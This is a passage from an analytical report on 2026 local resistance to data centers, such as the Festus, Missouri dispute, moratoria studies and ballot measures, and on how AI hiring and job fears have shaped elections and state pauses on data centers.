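Festus, Missouri, a small town near St. Louis, approved one of these agreements in March 2026. Eight days later, four council members lost their seats in an election. The city had already rezoned the land and signed a contract, and the developer still expects to build.

### Secret meetings, a vote and a lawsuit in Festus

The developer, CRG, is the real estate arm of Clayco. According to Leader Publications (2026), a local newspaper company, Clayco withdrew its plans for a 440-acre data center in St. Charles, Missouri, in August 2025 after a public outcry. That same month, CRG was discussing a site, zoning and utilities with officials in Festus. The city administrator, Greg Camp, told council members about the talks in a "confidential" email.

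Camp arranged at least five private meetings between CRG and council members. He limited how many members could attend at once, which avoided the state's open-meetings rules. Leader Publications, citing the television station KSDK, reports that residents learned this later from emails they requested. Camp said the talks were hypothetical because the city had no site plan or agreement yet.

In November, CRG announced it would spend $1 billion to $6 billion. The council rezoned the land on November 24 in front of more than 100 people at City Hall, most of them opposed. More than 1,400 residents signed a petition to require a public vote before the city approved any data center in the next decade, according to Government Technology. The organizer, Erica Carter, said some of her neighbors had never heard of a data center.

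On March 30, 2026, hundreds of opponents filled the high school gym for the vote on the agreement. About 25 of the 39 people who had signed up spoke before Mayor Sam Richards ended public comment, according to KRPS's *Festus council approves $6 billion data center plan despite massive public pushback* (2026). The council then approved the agreement 6 to 2. CRG has to pay for upgrades to water pipes, sewers and streets. The city attorney said the project could bring in $80 million a year for Festus and nearby taxing districts, and warned that without the agreement the city would lose much of its control over the site.

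The four council members lost on April 7, according to NPR Illinois' *After data center support, voters in a Missouri town oust incumbent council* (2026). Opponents filed a lawsuit the next day, asking a judge to cancel the rezoning and the agreement. Richards, who had already signed the contract, told the radio station KMOX that he still wasn't convinced most residents opposed the data center.

Residents next tried to recall Richards and three other council members. They gathered enough signatures for all four elections, although one petition had only 525, 29 more than it needed (Leader Publications). On June 8 the council refused to call the elections (Leader Publications, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A resident has asked a court to order the elections (Leader Publications).

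Opponents may have won some changes to the design. In late June, CRG (2026) presented a plan it called "meaningfully smaller" than the city's rules allowed, with a closed-loop cooling system and more space between the buildings and their neighbors. But in August a majority of the council, which by then included the new members, voted to annex more land for the project (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). In October, CRG's president said preliminary work was tentatively on schedule to begin in November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap*). The judge will hear arguments in the lawsuit on December 10 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

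The rezoning vote was probably the residents' best chance to stop the project, because the city didn't yet owe the developer anything. The vote came the same month CRG announced its plans.

### Referendums, recalls and elections elsewhere

Residents of other towns have tried several ways to overturn a decision or punish the officials who made it. The table draws on Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*; Mathur and Sharma's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026); Tulsa Flyer (2026); and Ziehm's *Data center-driven recall effort falls short*.

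| Place | What residents tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence, Missouri | Referendum on a tax break | City refused, and a judge agreed |
| Independence, Missouri | Voting out supporters of the tax break | Two council members lost |
| Joplin, Missouri | Referendums on annexation and rezoning | About 2,800 of 5,000 signatures |
| Marana, Arizona | Referendum on a rezoning | Clerk rejected petitions without legal descriptions of the land |
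| Sand Springs, Oklahoma | Recall of council members | Too few verified signatures |
| Edgecombe County, North Carolina | Primary challenge to a commissioner | Four-term incumbent lost |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Recall of the mayor | About 1,200 of 1,591 signatures |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Voter approval for large tax districts | Passed with 66% |

In these cases, opponents had more success in regular elections than in special ones. A recall or referendum needs many valid signatures in a short time, and officials or judges can still block it. The table doesn't show how often officials who support data centers lose, because reporters are more likely to cover an upset than an incumbent's easy win.

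Even a successful vote can come too late to stop a project. In Port Washington, construction had already begun when the recall campaign started (TMJ4). The new rule requires voters to approve special tax districts worth more than $10 million, so it mainly affects future projects. Business groups have sued to block it (Wisconsin Public Radio). Residents have also sued, claiming the city held illegal closed meetings. If the court sides with them, it could void the developer's agreement (FOX6 News, *Port Washington data center; lawsuit alleges open meetings violations*).

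### Why people object

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition was higher in the Midwest and South, where most of the planned data centers are, than on either coast. It hardly varied with income, education or whether people lived in a city.

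In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used an AI model to sort 798 Reddit posts into those for and against data centers, then grouped the opposing arguments.

| Reason | Gallup, share of opponents | Koyama and colleagues, share of opposing arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of water, energy and other resources | 50% (18% water, 18% energy) | 43% |
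| Pollution, including noise | 16% | — |
| Quality of life, including traffic and loss of land for other uses | About 20% | — |
| Higher bills and other costs | About 20% | — |
| Unfair or secret decisions about sites | — | 34% |
| Political opposition | — | 13% |
| Accountability of politicians and companies | — | 8% |

Most of the remaining opponents in Gallup's study mentioned AI itself. Neither study has a separate category for farmland, but some of the people who wanted the land kept for other uses probably meant farming.

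Secrecy is a major theme on Reddit but not among the reasons Gallup published for opposing data centers. Most people in a national poll have never dealt with a developer, while many Reddit posts are about particular disputes. But Reddit users don't represent the public, and Koyama and colleagues probably overstate the amount of opposition because they counted as opposition any post reporting that a data center had been rejected, even if the poster expressed no opinion.

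Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026) summarizes a symposium whose participants thought that the main concerns in many places were losing a community's way of life and control over its future. They also thought confidentiality agreements made residents feel blindsided. A speaker in Festus similarly said she wasn't against growth but wanted "a real voice." The symposium reflects the judgment of people who study or work with rural communities, though, and only about a fifth of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned quality of life. If the participants are right, a developer that solves the water problem may still face most of the same opponents.

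Fear of AI doesn't seem to explain the recent rise in opposition. Between early spring and early summer 2026, the share of adults who opposed a new data center in their area rose from 49% to 61%, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Over the same months, the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%. Heavy AI users were much less worried than nonusers about AI's effect on the country, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60%, compared with 64%).

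Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. A quarter chose that answer in the summer, so some of Gallup's 71% may not feel strongly. Given both polls, it is risky to treat opposition to a nearby data center as support for slowing AI development.

### Campaigns in Black communities

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the national movement to Memphis, Tennessee. Black-led groups there, including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, challenged both the pollution from a data center built by Elon Musk's xAI and the lack of public oversight. They see this as environmental racism, in which Black neighborhoods get the pollution from industrial projects and other people get most of the benefits.

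Like white rural opponents, the Memphis groups want a say before a company builds. But many rural residents are trying to keep out the first large industrial site in their area, while the Memphis groups are also dealing with one that already operates. Utility bills are another common concern. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on doors.

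An 18-month moratorium failed in the Memphis City Council on a 6–6 vote. On October 20 the council passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The pause gives the city time to write zoning rules, but pausing new projects does little for people who live near an existing one.

### Where local governments have adopted restrictions

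The most complete national study is Miklian's, from November 2026. It matches 2,191 data center projects with 603 moratoria and other restrictions that local governments adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. The restrictions cover all or part of 445 of the country's 3,222 counties and similar areas. Local governments adopted 534 of the restrictions in 2026, 58 in 2025 and 11 in the eight years before that.

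The totals may change, because 234 of the restrictions are marked for further checking. The systematic search took place in mid-2026, so it may also have missed some older restrictions that had expired. But only a very large number of missing records would change the finding that restrictions spread very quickly in 2026.

Of the 445 counties, 256 (57.5%) had no data center project on record. Some councils are evidently acting before a developer arrives. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week after the November election although it had no applications for a large data center, according to Greenwood. Elsewhere, officials may have known about a project that was still secret, as officials in Festus did for months.

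A known project still makes a restriction more likely. Governments adopted one in 27% of counties with a project on record and in 10% of counties without one. To find out when they acted, Miklian followed each county month by month until its first restriction. In simplified form, the model is

P_it = α_t + β × A_it

where P_it is the chance that county *i* adopts its first restriction in month *t*, α_t captures changes that affected all counties that month, and A_it is 1 if a developer had announced a project there and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β is 0.89 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.25.

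When the analysis separates early months from later ones, the increase is 1.76 points a month for the first six months, or about 10 points in total, and 0.38 points a month for the next six, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This result is fairly firm because adoption is otherwise rare, at about one for every 1,000 months of county records, and because the increase also appears when Miklian compares counties within the same state.

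There is much less evidence that restrictions spread from one county to the next through shared opposition groups. A county's monthly chance of adopting a restriction rose by an estimated 5.8 percentage points when a neighboring county with the same group had just adopted one. The estimate depends on only five adoptions, so the interval is wide, from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 12.7. Groups may also choose to work in counties that were already likely to adopt restrictions.

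Local news seems to help people find out about projects, but not necessarily to stop them. In counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered 60% of projects by the month they were announced, compared with 40% in other counties. Yet counties with and without such coverage adopted restrictions at almost the same rate over the next five months (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). These results therefore don't fully support Miklian's conclusion that opponents are more likely to succeed where local media are strong and neighboring communities have already won.

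### Whether restrictions stop construction

By October 2026, construction had started on 16% of the 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47% of 788 other projects.

Much of that gap comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so those 86 had at most ten months to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so early restrictions may have had no effect on construction.

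The restrictions may also have had a larger effect than the estimate suggests. Miklian counts a project as restricted if any local government in its county adopted a restriction, even one that applies only in another town. Independence's moratorium exempts the data center already under review there, but the study still counts it as restricted. Misclassifying projects this way tends to make a real effect look smaller.

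Cancellations are just as hard to interpret. Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects, or 22%, compared with 9% of the others. But ten of the 24 were canceled before the restriction, and six in the same month. Only eight were clearly canceled after a restriction, and some of those may have failed because of money or problems connecting to the grid.

Miklian found that restrictions worked better where residents had not already organized, after expecting the opposite. In counties where opposition was recorded before the restriction, construction had started on 17 of 71 projects, compared with one of 39 in the other counties. After the adjustments, the difference was 18.8 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 31.1.

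One possible reason is that residents often organize after a developer has applied for a permit, when a moratorium is least likely to apply. In March 2026, Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for 180 days, but let two projects that were already seeking permits continue under the old rules. If a council acts before anyone complains, its moratorium may come early enough to cover a project.

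The opposition records are too unreliable to settle this. In a sample of 100 entries from the main database, the source excerpts fully supported the named group's involvement in only seven cases and partly supported it in ten. Some of the 39 projects may also have faced unrecorded opposition, which would make the contrast with the other 71 misleading.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters supported limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, an article for the election website Ballotpedia. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Miklian counts 42 votes and no exceptions. The two lists mostly agree:

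| Type of measure | Bonatesta | Miklian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding limits, approved | 25 | 26 |
| Advisory votes against data centers, approved | 2 | 3 |
| Binding permission for projects, defeated | 6 | 6 |
| Advisory votes for data centers, defeated | 7 | 7 |
| Development review rule in Harwood, North Dakota, defeated | 1 | — |
| Total | 41 | 42 |

Ballotpedia's one exception is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Miklian includes only questions specifically about data centers, which is probably why Harwood isn't on that list. Miklian also counts two more restrictive measures than Ballotpedia does. The lists must differ in other ways too, because Ballotpedia's covers ten states and Miklian's covers eight, and omitting North Dakota explains only one of the two missing states. These differences don't change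 the overall result.

Support for the restrictive side ranged from 60% to 88%, with a median of 77%. But opponents of data centers had initiated many of these votes. Residents' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Towns where people were content with a data center had little reason to hold a vote. The results are good evidence that organized opponents can win, but they probably overstate opposition in an average town.

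Opposition included many Republicans. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match with 2024 election results, 29 had voted for Trump. In Trenton, Ohio, Trump received 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, and 80% supported the restriction in 2026. Even if every Harris voter there supported it, about three-quarters of Trump voters must have too, assuming much the same people voted in both years. In Granville, Ohio, where Harris won 65%, support was similar, at 82%.

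### Delays, better terms and projects that move

The most widely quoted estimate, from the dispute tracker Data Center Watch, is that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects between May 2024 and March 2025, as Koyama and colleagues report. Nearly all of the restrictions in Miklian's study came later, so the current total is probably much higher.

But the figure is a poor measure of how much investment the country lost. It includes the full budget of a project that opens a year late, and it can include the full budget of one that a company builds somewhere else. Announced budgets are also rough. CRG's first figures for Festus ranged from $1 billion to $6 billion, so this project alone could change a national total by $5 billion.

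The Festus project seems to have moved there from St. Charles. After St. Charles residents drove CRG away, its next proposal was in Festus, a smaller town whose officials were willing to negotiate in private. Festus residents also organized, but only after the council had rezoned the land. If this happens often, opposition protects places that organize early by pushing data centers to places that learn about them later.

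Nobody has measured how often canceled projects move elsewhere. That would require following each developer from a canceled site to its next one, which Miklian's study doesn't do. A move is also not always a loss for the place that gets the project. The head of Georgia's chamber of commerce told Mathur and Sharma that a rural community in the south of the state is now trying to attract a data center after losing its biggest employer and 70% of its tax base. Port Washington's mayor told a reporter that he worried more about what would happen to the schools and roads without development.

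A company that moves a project loses time and may have to accept a worse site, but it can still build the same amount of computing capacity. Building that much gets harder as more places refuse data centers in advance, and Brookings' symposium concluded that local opposition would soon become the main limit on where they can be built. So far, most of the documented effects are smaller: a few months' delay, a revised design, or a council that is more careful with the next developer.

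## How AI jobs and job fears have affected votes so far

Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have no local project to fight, so any effect on their votes should appear mainly in state and national elections. There is little direct evidence of such an effect yet. The most detailed study looks at places where employers were hiring people with AI skills, not places where AI had put people out of work.

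### AI hiring and the 2024 presidential vote

Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared how about 2,700 counties voted in 2020 and 2024. They used millions of online job postings to measure how much more often employers in each county asked for AI skills. In simplified form, the score for county *c* is

ΔA_c = Σ_j s_cj × (a_cj,2023 − a_cj,2019)

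where s_cj is occupation *j*'s share of the county's jobs in about 2009, and a_cj is the share of local postings in that occupation that mention AI skills. Suppose programmers hold 10% of a county's jobs, and the share of programming postings that mention AI rises from 2% to 3%. Programming then adds 0.1 percentage points to the county's score, which is about one standard deviation.

Each increase of one standard deviation raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 4.6. Antoniades and colleagues compared counties within the same congressional district and adjusted for education, race, unemployment, Covid-19, robots and Chinese imports. They calculated that an unmeasured cause would have to be stronger than import competition to overturn the result.

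The study also included a placebo test, which looks for an effect in a period when there shouldn't be one. Between 2016 and 2020, when few companies used AI, the estimated effect on the Democratic vote was only 0.4 points and could easily be chance. But AI hiring predicted a 2.7-point increase in the chance that a county flipped to the Democrats, a statistically significant result. The test is therefore reassuring about the study's findings on vote share, but not about its findings on which counties flipped.

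Antoniades and colleagues describe their score as the share of job-market tightness that comes from AI. Tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. If A is the number of AI vacancies, V is all vacancies and U is the number of unemployed people, that share is

(A / U) / (V / U) = A / V

The unemployed cancel out. A county can therefore score high when jobs are scarce, as long as more of the remaining postings mention AI.

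Antoniades and colleagues measure AI hiring using each county's own job postings, whereas an ordinary shift-share measure would use a national change, so a local boom could raise both AI hiring and support for the president's party. They treat the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the outside shock that set off the hiring, but their measure starts in 2019 and includes three years of earlier growth.

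The vote data may have a more basic problem. According to the study's summary statistics, the Democratic share rose by an average of 5 points per county between 2020 and 2024, and by 71 points in one county. Kamala Harris did worse than Joe Biden nationally, so the figures for some counties are probably wrong. The unadjusted pattern is also uneven. Across five groups of counties, ordered from least to most AI hiring, the average Democratic gain falls from 5.1 points in the first group to 3.2 in the fourth, then rises to 7.5 in the fifth. The 3.4-point estimate should be checked against corrected returns before anyone relies on its size.

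### Satisfied residents and educated newcomers

Antoniades and colleagues propose two ways AI hiring could have helped Democrats. Residents may have rewarded the president's party for a good local economy (economic voting), or the new jobs may have attracted educated people who were already likely to vote Democratic (a composition effect).

The evidence for economic voting is stronger. The Democratic vote rose by about 5 points in Republican strongholds, where there were many votes to win, and by about 2 points in Democratic ones. In a large national survey, moderates and independents in places with more AI hiring became more likely to approve of Biden. They were also less likely to be unemployed and thought better of the economy.

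As evidence for the composition effect, Antoniades and colleagues show that AI hiring raised the share of university-educated residents in Democratic counties but not in Republican strongholds. They also followed about 5,900 people from 2020 to 2024. Those who moved to districts with more AI hiring tended to be more educated but were no more likely to call themselves liberal.

Their party loyalties support the theory even less. Among people who stayed in the same district, one standard deviation more AI hiring went with a 10.7-point higher chance of being a Democrat, but that relationship almost disappeared among people who moved. AI jobs may have attracted graduates, but these results don't suggest that they attracted Democrats.

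### A gain for the left or for the president's party

Antoniades and colleagues conclude that AI can increase support for the left, but they acknowledge that the party in office during the period they studied was only "coincidentally" left-wing. If voters were rewarding Biden for local jobs, the same hiring under a Republican president should help Republicans.

Let C be the Democrats' gain from AI hiring whichever party holds the White House, and E the reward that goes to the president's party. The effect on the Democratic vote is then

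- C + E under a Democratic president
- C − E under a Republican president

The 2024 election gives only the sum of C, the effect that favors Democrats whoever is in office, and E, the reward for the party in office. That sum is 3.4 points, which could be all C, all E or any mixture of the two. The 2028 election could separate them because Donald Trump is now president, so any reward for the party in office would go to Republicans. If AI hiring again raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points, E would be zero and the claim about the left would look right. If it lowered the Democratic vote by 3.4 points, C would be zero and the whole effect would be a reward for the party in office. If it lowered the Democratic vote by 1.4 points, C would be 1 point and E would be 2.4 points.

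The placebo period doesn't provide this test, even though Trump was president for most of it, because there was too little AI hiring between 2016 and 2020 for voters to reward anyone for it.

The larger effect in Republican strongholds and the lack of Democratic newcomers both suggest that most of the gain went to the president's party. Still, voters don't always reward the president for a boom. Fracking kept growing under Barack Obama, a Democrat, but it helped Republicans, who supported drilling more.

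AI could also be eliminating many office jobs by 2028. Voters might then punish a Republican president in the same cities where AI hiring is strongest, and the result would look like a lasting gain for the left. A study of that election would need to measure local job losses as well as AI hiring.

### Why Democrats use AI more at work

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses a large recurring Gallup survey to study individual workers instead of counties. In early 2026, 30.1% of employed Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25% of Republicans.

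Most of this gap comes from education and the kinds of jobs people have. In a February version of the study, which used data from 2024 and 2025, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at least a few times a week. In that sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. After Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education and other personal characteristics, the gap fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Among similar people in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI often.

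Beliefs about losing a job to AI have followed a different pattern from AI use. In the earlier data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could be due to chance. By the first quarter of 2026, the partisan gap was 4.2 points. Bloom and Makridis found that differences in people's work didn't explain this gap the way they explained the gap in AI use.

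People don't change occupations enough in a few months to produce a new gap, so politics or news coverage is a more likely cause. Democrats may also have become more pessimistic about their jobs because a Republican was president. But the gap appears in a single quarter of data, and later surveys could show it was temporary.

### What worried workers want from government

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI regulation in spring and summer 2026. The table gives the results by party from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), except for worry among employed people, which comes from its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

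| Share who | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Said government had done too little to regulate AI, spring | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Said the same, summer | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Expected AI to harm employment, summer | 66% | 57% | 50% |
| Worried about losing their job or hours to AI, employed people, spring | 50% | 41% | 32% |
| Opposed new data centers in their area, spring | 57% | 51% | 39% |
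| Said the same, summer | 69% | 53% | 54% |

The figures for independents are the least reliable, because each survey included only about 160 of them. Annenberg's press release also gives the spring figure for regulation as 72% instead of 61%.

The partisan gap in job worry is much larger in Annenberg's survey than in Gallup's, but the questions differ. Annenberg also asked about reduced hours, and people can worry about something they think is unlikely. In both parties, more people wanted regulation than were worried about their own work. In the summer, more people expected AI to harm privacy (69%) and children's online safety (61%) than jobs (58%), so much of the demand for regulation may have little to do with employment.

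Many people who want regulation also doubt that it will work. Most Americans in a CBS News poll didn't think government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, though Republicans were divided. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats want regulation more than Republicans do, but they probably have less confidence in the government because their party doesn't control it.

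Annenberg didn't ask about retraining, income support or slower adoption, so its results don't show which of these a worried worker would choose. Baobao Zhang found experimentally that messages about automation had little effect on policy views. According to Antoniades and colleagues, later experimental work by Anil Menon and Zhang found that messages about how quickly AI might develop didn't change those views either.

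Other experiments have found that some workers feel economically insecure because of AI. Antoniades and colleagues are skeptical of these experiments because many ask people to imagine losing their job to AI, and the wording can strongly affect the answers. They also point out that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and won little support. But that was before ChatGPT, and a similar campaign might do better now.

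Politicians don't have a clear answer for these workers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, suggested training programs and rules on AI-related layoffs. Mamo acknowledged that it would be hard to prove AI had caused a particular layoff. Nick Penniman, who runs a political reform group, questioned whether proposed basic income payments would be large enough.

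### Where displaced professionals might turn

GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports a prediction that white-collar professionals will become a pivotal group of voters as AI spreads. Forecasters disagree about how these professionals would vote.

One forecast is that professionals whose jobs are exposed to AI will move left, toward candidates who promise to protect workers and tax AI's winners. Antoniades and colleagues cite a study that found signs of young people moving left in response to AI. Many exposed professionals are already Democrats, so the change could appear mainly in primaries, with left-wing candidates defeating moderates.

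In Western Europe, by contrast, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution and the left, and more supportive of the mainstream right. The proposed reason is that they expect higher pay from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs. If so, their views could change quickly once they started losing work.

Professionals might also turn against both parties. Saunders's *AIPolitics 18* describes each party's leaders as divided over AI. Among Democrats, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren are critics, while Gavin Newsom is more favorable to the industry. Among Republicans, Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon are critics, while JD Vance and Elon Musk want faster development. A laid-off analyst who wanted strict limits on AI could find allies and opponents in either party.

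Voters seem to notice that the parties are hard to tell apart on AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 24% said Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump, the highest share among eight issues. But 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, so most voters' views on the issue still depend partly on their party.

The last possibility is that people will blame something else, such as immigration or interest rates, as many may have done when robots took over factory work. This seems less likely with AI, because so many people already expect it to eliminate jobs. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce employment over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago*. But people who expect this may still not blame AI when they are turned down for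 a job.

For now, Democrats probably have the most to gain from these fears, because they are out of power and their voters are more worried. That advantage could disappear if they won the presidency before the job losses came. All these forecasts also concern a group that is still small. Young people who never got hired may not behave like experienced workers who lost their careers.

### New York's June 2026 primaries

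On June 23, 2026, candidates endorsed by Zohran Mamdani, New York City's democratic socialist mayor, defeated established Democrats in several congressional primaries. *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes these results partly to educated workers' fear of AI. Its main evidence is that Manhattan ranks among the counties most exposed to AI on the map by Muro and colleagues.

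That correlation is too weak to support the claim. Manhattan is one county, and only one of the city's five boroughs. The map doesn't show whether people in exposed jobs voted for or against Mamdani's candidates, or whether they were worried about AI. Lichtenberg also acknowledges that the causes are disputed.

Other explanations are plausible. Mamdani campaigned on rent and the cost of living, which matter to many young graduates whether or not AI can do their jobs. Younger voters might also prefer new candidates for reasons unrelated to work.

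Precinct results could provide a better test. Researchers could compare neighborhoods whose residents are similar in age, income, rent and education but that have different shares of workers in exposed jobs. If the more exposed neighborhoods had moved further toward left-wing candidates since ChatGPT's release, the explanation would be more convincing. Surveying primary voters about their jobs and reasons for voting would be better still.

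### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but AI was not a major reason voters gave. According to Mills, only 1% of respondents in a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, said AI had driven their vote, and no other listed option scored lower. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose democracy.

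The 1% figure may understate the effect of job fears, because someone worried about losing work to AI could have answered "the economy." Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years learning a trade or profession that AI would then take over. But he thought many voters were upset about losing control in a fast-changing world, not about anything specific AI had done.

Voters did want action against the industry. When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Action on an issue can therefore have wide support even when the issue decides few votes, which gives a new Congress some reason to act.

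*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers, rather than fear for jobs, with helping Democrats win. That is hard to confirm, since Republican areas also voted for local limits on data centers. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of data centers before the election, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

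Election returns alone can't isolate the effect of AI, because nearly 19 in 20 counties shifted away from Trump, according to Crust News' *94.8% of U.S. Counties Shifted Away from Trump* (2026). If a county highly exposed to AI moved toward the Democrats, the shift doesn't show that AI was the cause.

The swing extended beyond office workers. The Center for American Progress' *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* found that working-class voters moved away from Republicans in nearly every Senate race. The Associated Press' *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) describes a broad Democratic recovery among groups that had moved to Trump in 2024.

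No study appears to have compared the swing in more and less exposed counties. A study could use the 2022 and 2026 House results, adjusting for education, income and earlier voting. It would also have to separate places where companies were hiring AI specialists from places where they had stopped hiring junior staff. That would be difficult, because both were probably happening in many cities, including San Francisco and New York.

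## How local interests reach state and national AI rules

People who gain or lose from AI can affect AI governance even if they don't decide a national election. A state that refuses sites for data centers limits how much computing capacity companies can build there, and its tax and utility laws change what that capacity costs. State legislatures also write rules for AI models, though Congress can override them. Members of Congress need votes from places where companies build data centers and from places where AI threatens office jobs.

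### Statewide pauses in New York, Maine and Texas

New York was the first state to pause large data centers, although it had little construction to stop. The state has well over a hundred data centers, though Fortune's headline for an Associated Press story by Izaguirre (2026) called it "a state without nearly any data centers." Pew counted only six planned sites. But in May 2026, developers were asking to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, according to Linklaters (2026). Some of those requests were probably speculative, as many in Ohio turned out to be.

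That same month, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ruled out "a flat-out moratorium" because she didn't want to be inhospitable to a growing industry (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*, 2026). On June 4, the legislature passed a one-year pause anyway, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). On July 14, Hochul imposed her own pause by executive order and later made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

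New York Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops state environmental permits for data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, for up to a year, while the state studies their effects. It doesn't cover local permits, applications that were already complete, or data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The legislature's bill would cover data centers starting at 20 megawatts. It had not yet reached Hochul on December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). More than two-thirds of each house voted for the bill, enough to override a veto if they all voted the same way again, but New York's legislature rarely overrides vetoes.

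A project in one Maine town led the governor to veto a statewide pause on large data centers. In April 2026, the legislature voted to freeze permits for data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Nearly all Democratic legislators supported the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, said she would have signed it if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. Mills expected the project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

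The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to support the project. According to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover' for key veto* (O'Connor, 2026), the developer had asked for local letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto. The town may still have been sincere, since it had worked on the project for two years. But Maine gave up its pause for a project that may never open. Seven weeks after the veto, the developer reportedly said it didn't intend to go ahead (LaFlamme, *Plan for $550M data center in Jay on hold, official says*, 2026). The mill's owner applied for new permits in November, and a day later Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" (Valigra, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'*, 2026).

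Texas had far more to lose from a pause. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed a 20-year sales tax exemption for large data centers in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development." By summer 2026, rural communities were objecting to projects, and Abbott was campaigning to end the tax break. In August he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection, and in September he stopped their state environmental permits. According to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026), some construction permits got through an automated filing system anyway, and the state had to suspend 17 of them.

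Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted he would lift the pause as soon as voting ended. His office told the environmental agency on November 13 that the grid operator had finished collecting information, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. The grid operator plans to publish its findings on December 10. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has promised a new moratorium that would last until the legislature passes permanent protections.

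### How much computing capacity a pause removes

After the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short moratoria that could affect about 45% of the country's planned data-center capacity, according to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the AI news site Transformer. The amount of capacity the country actually loses also depends on how much of it companies move:

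L = r × (1 − m)

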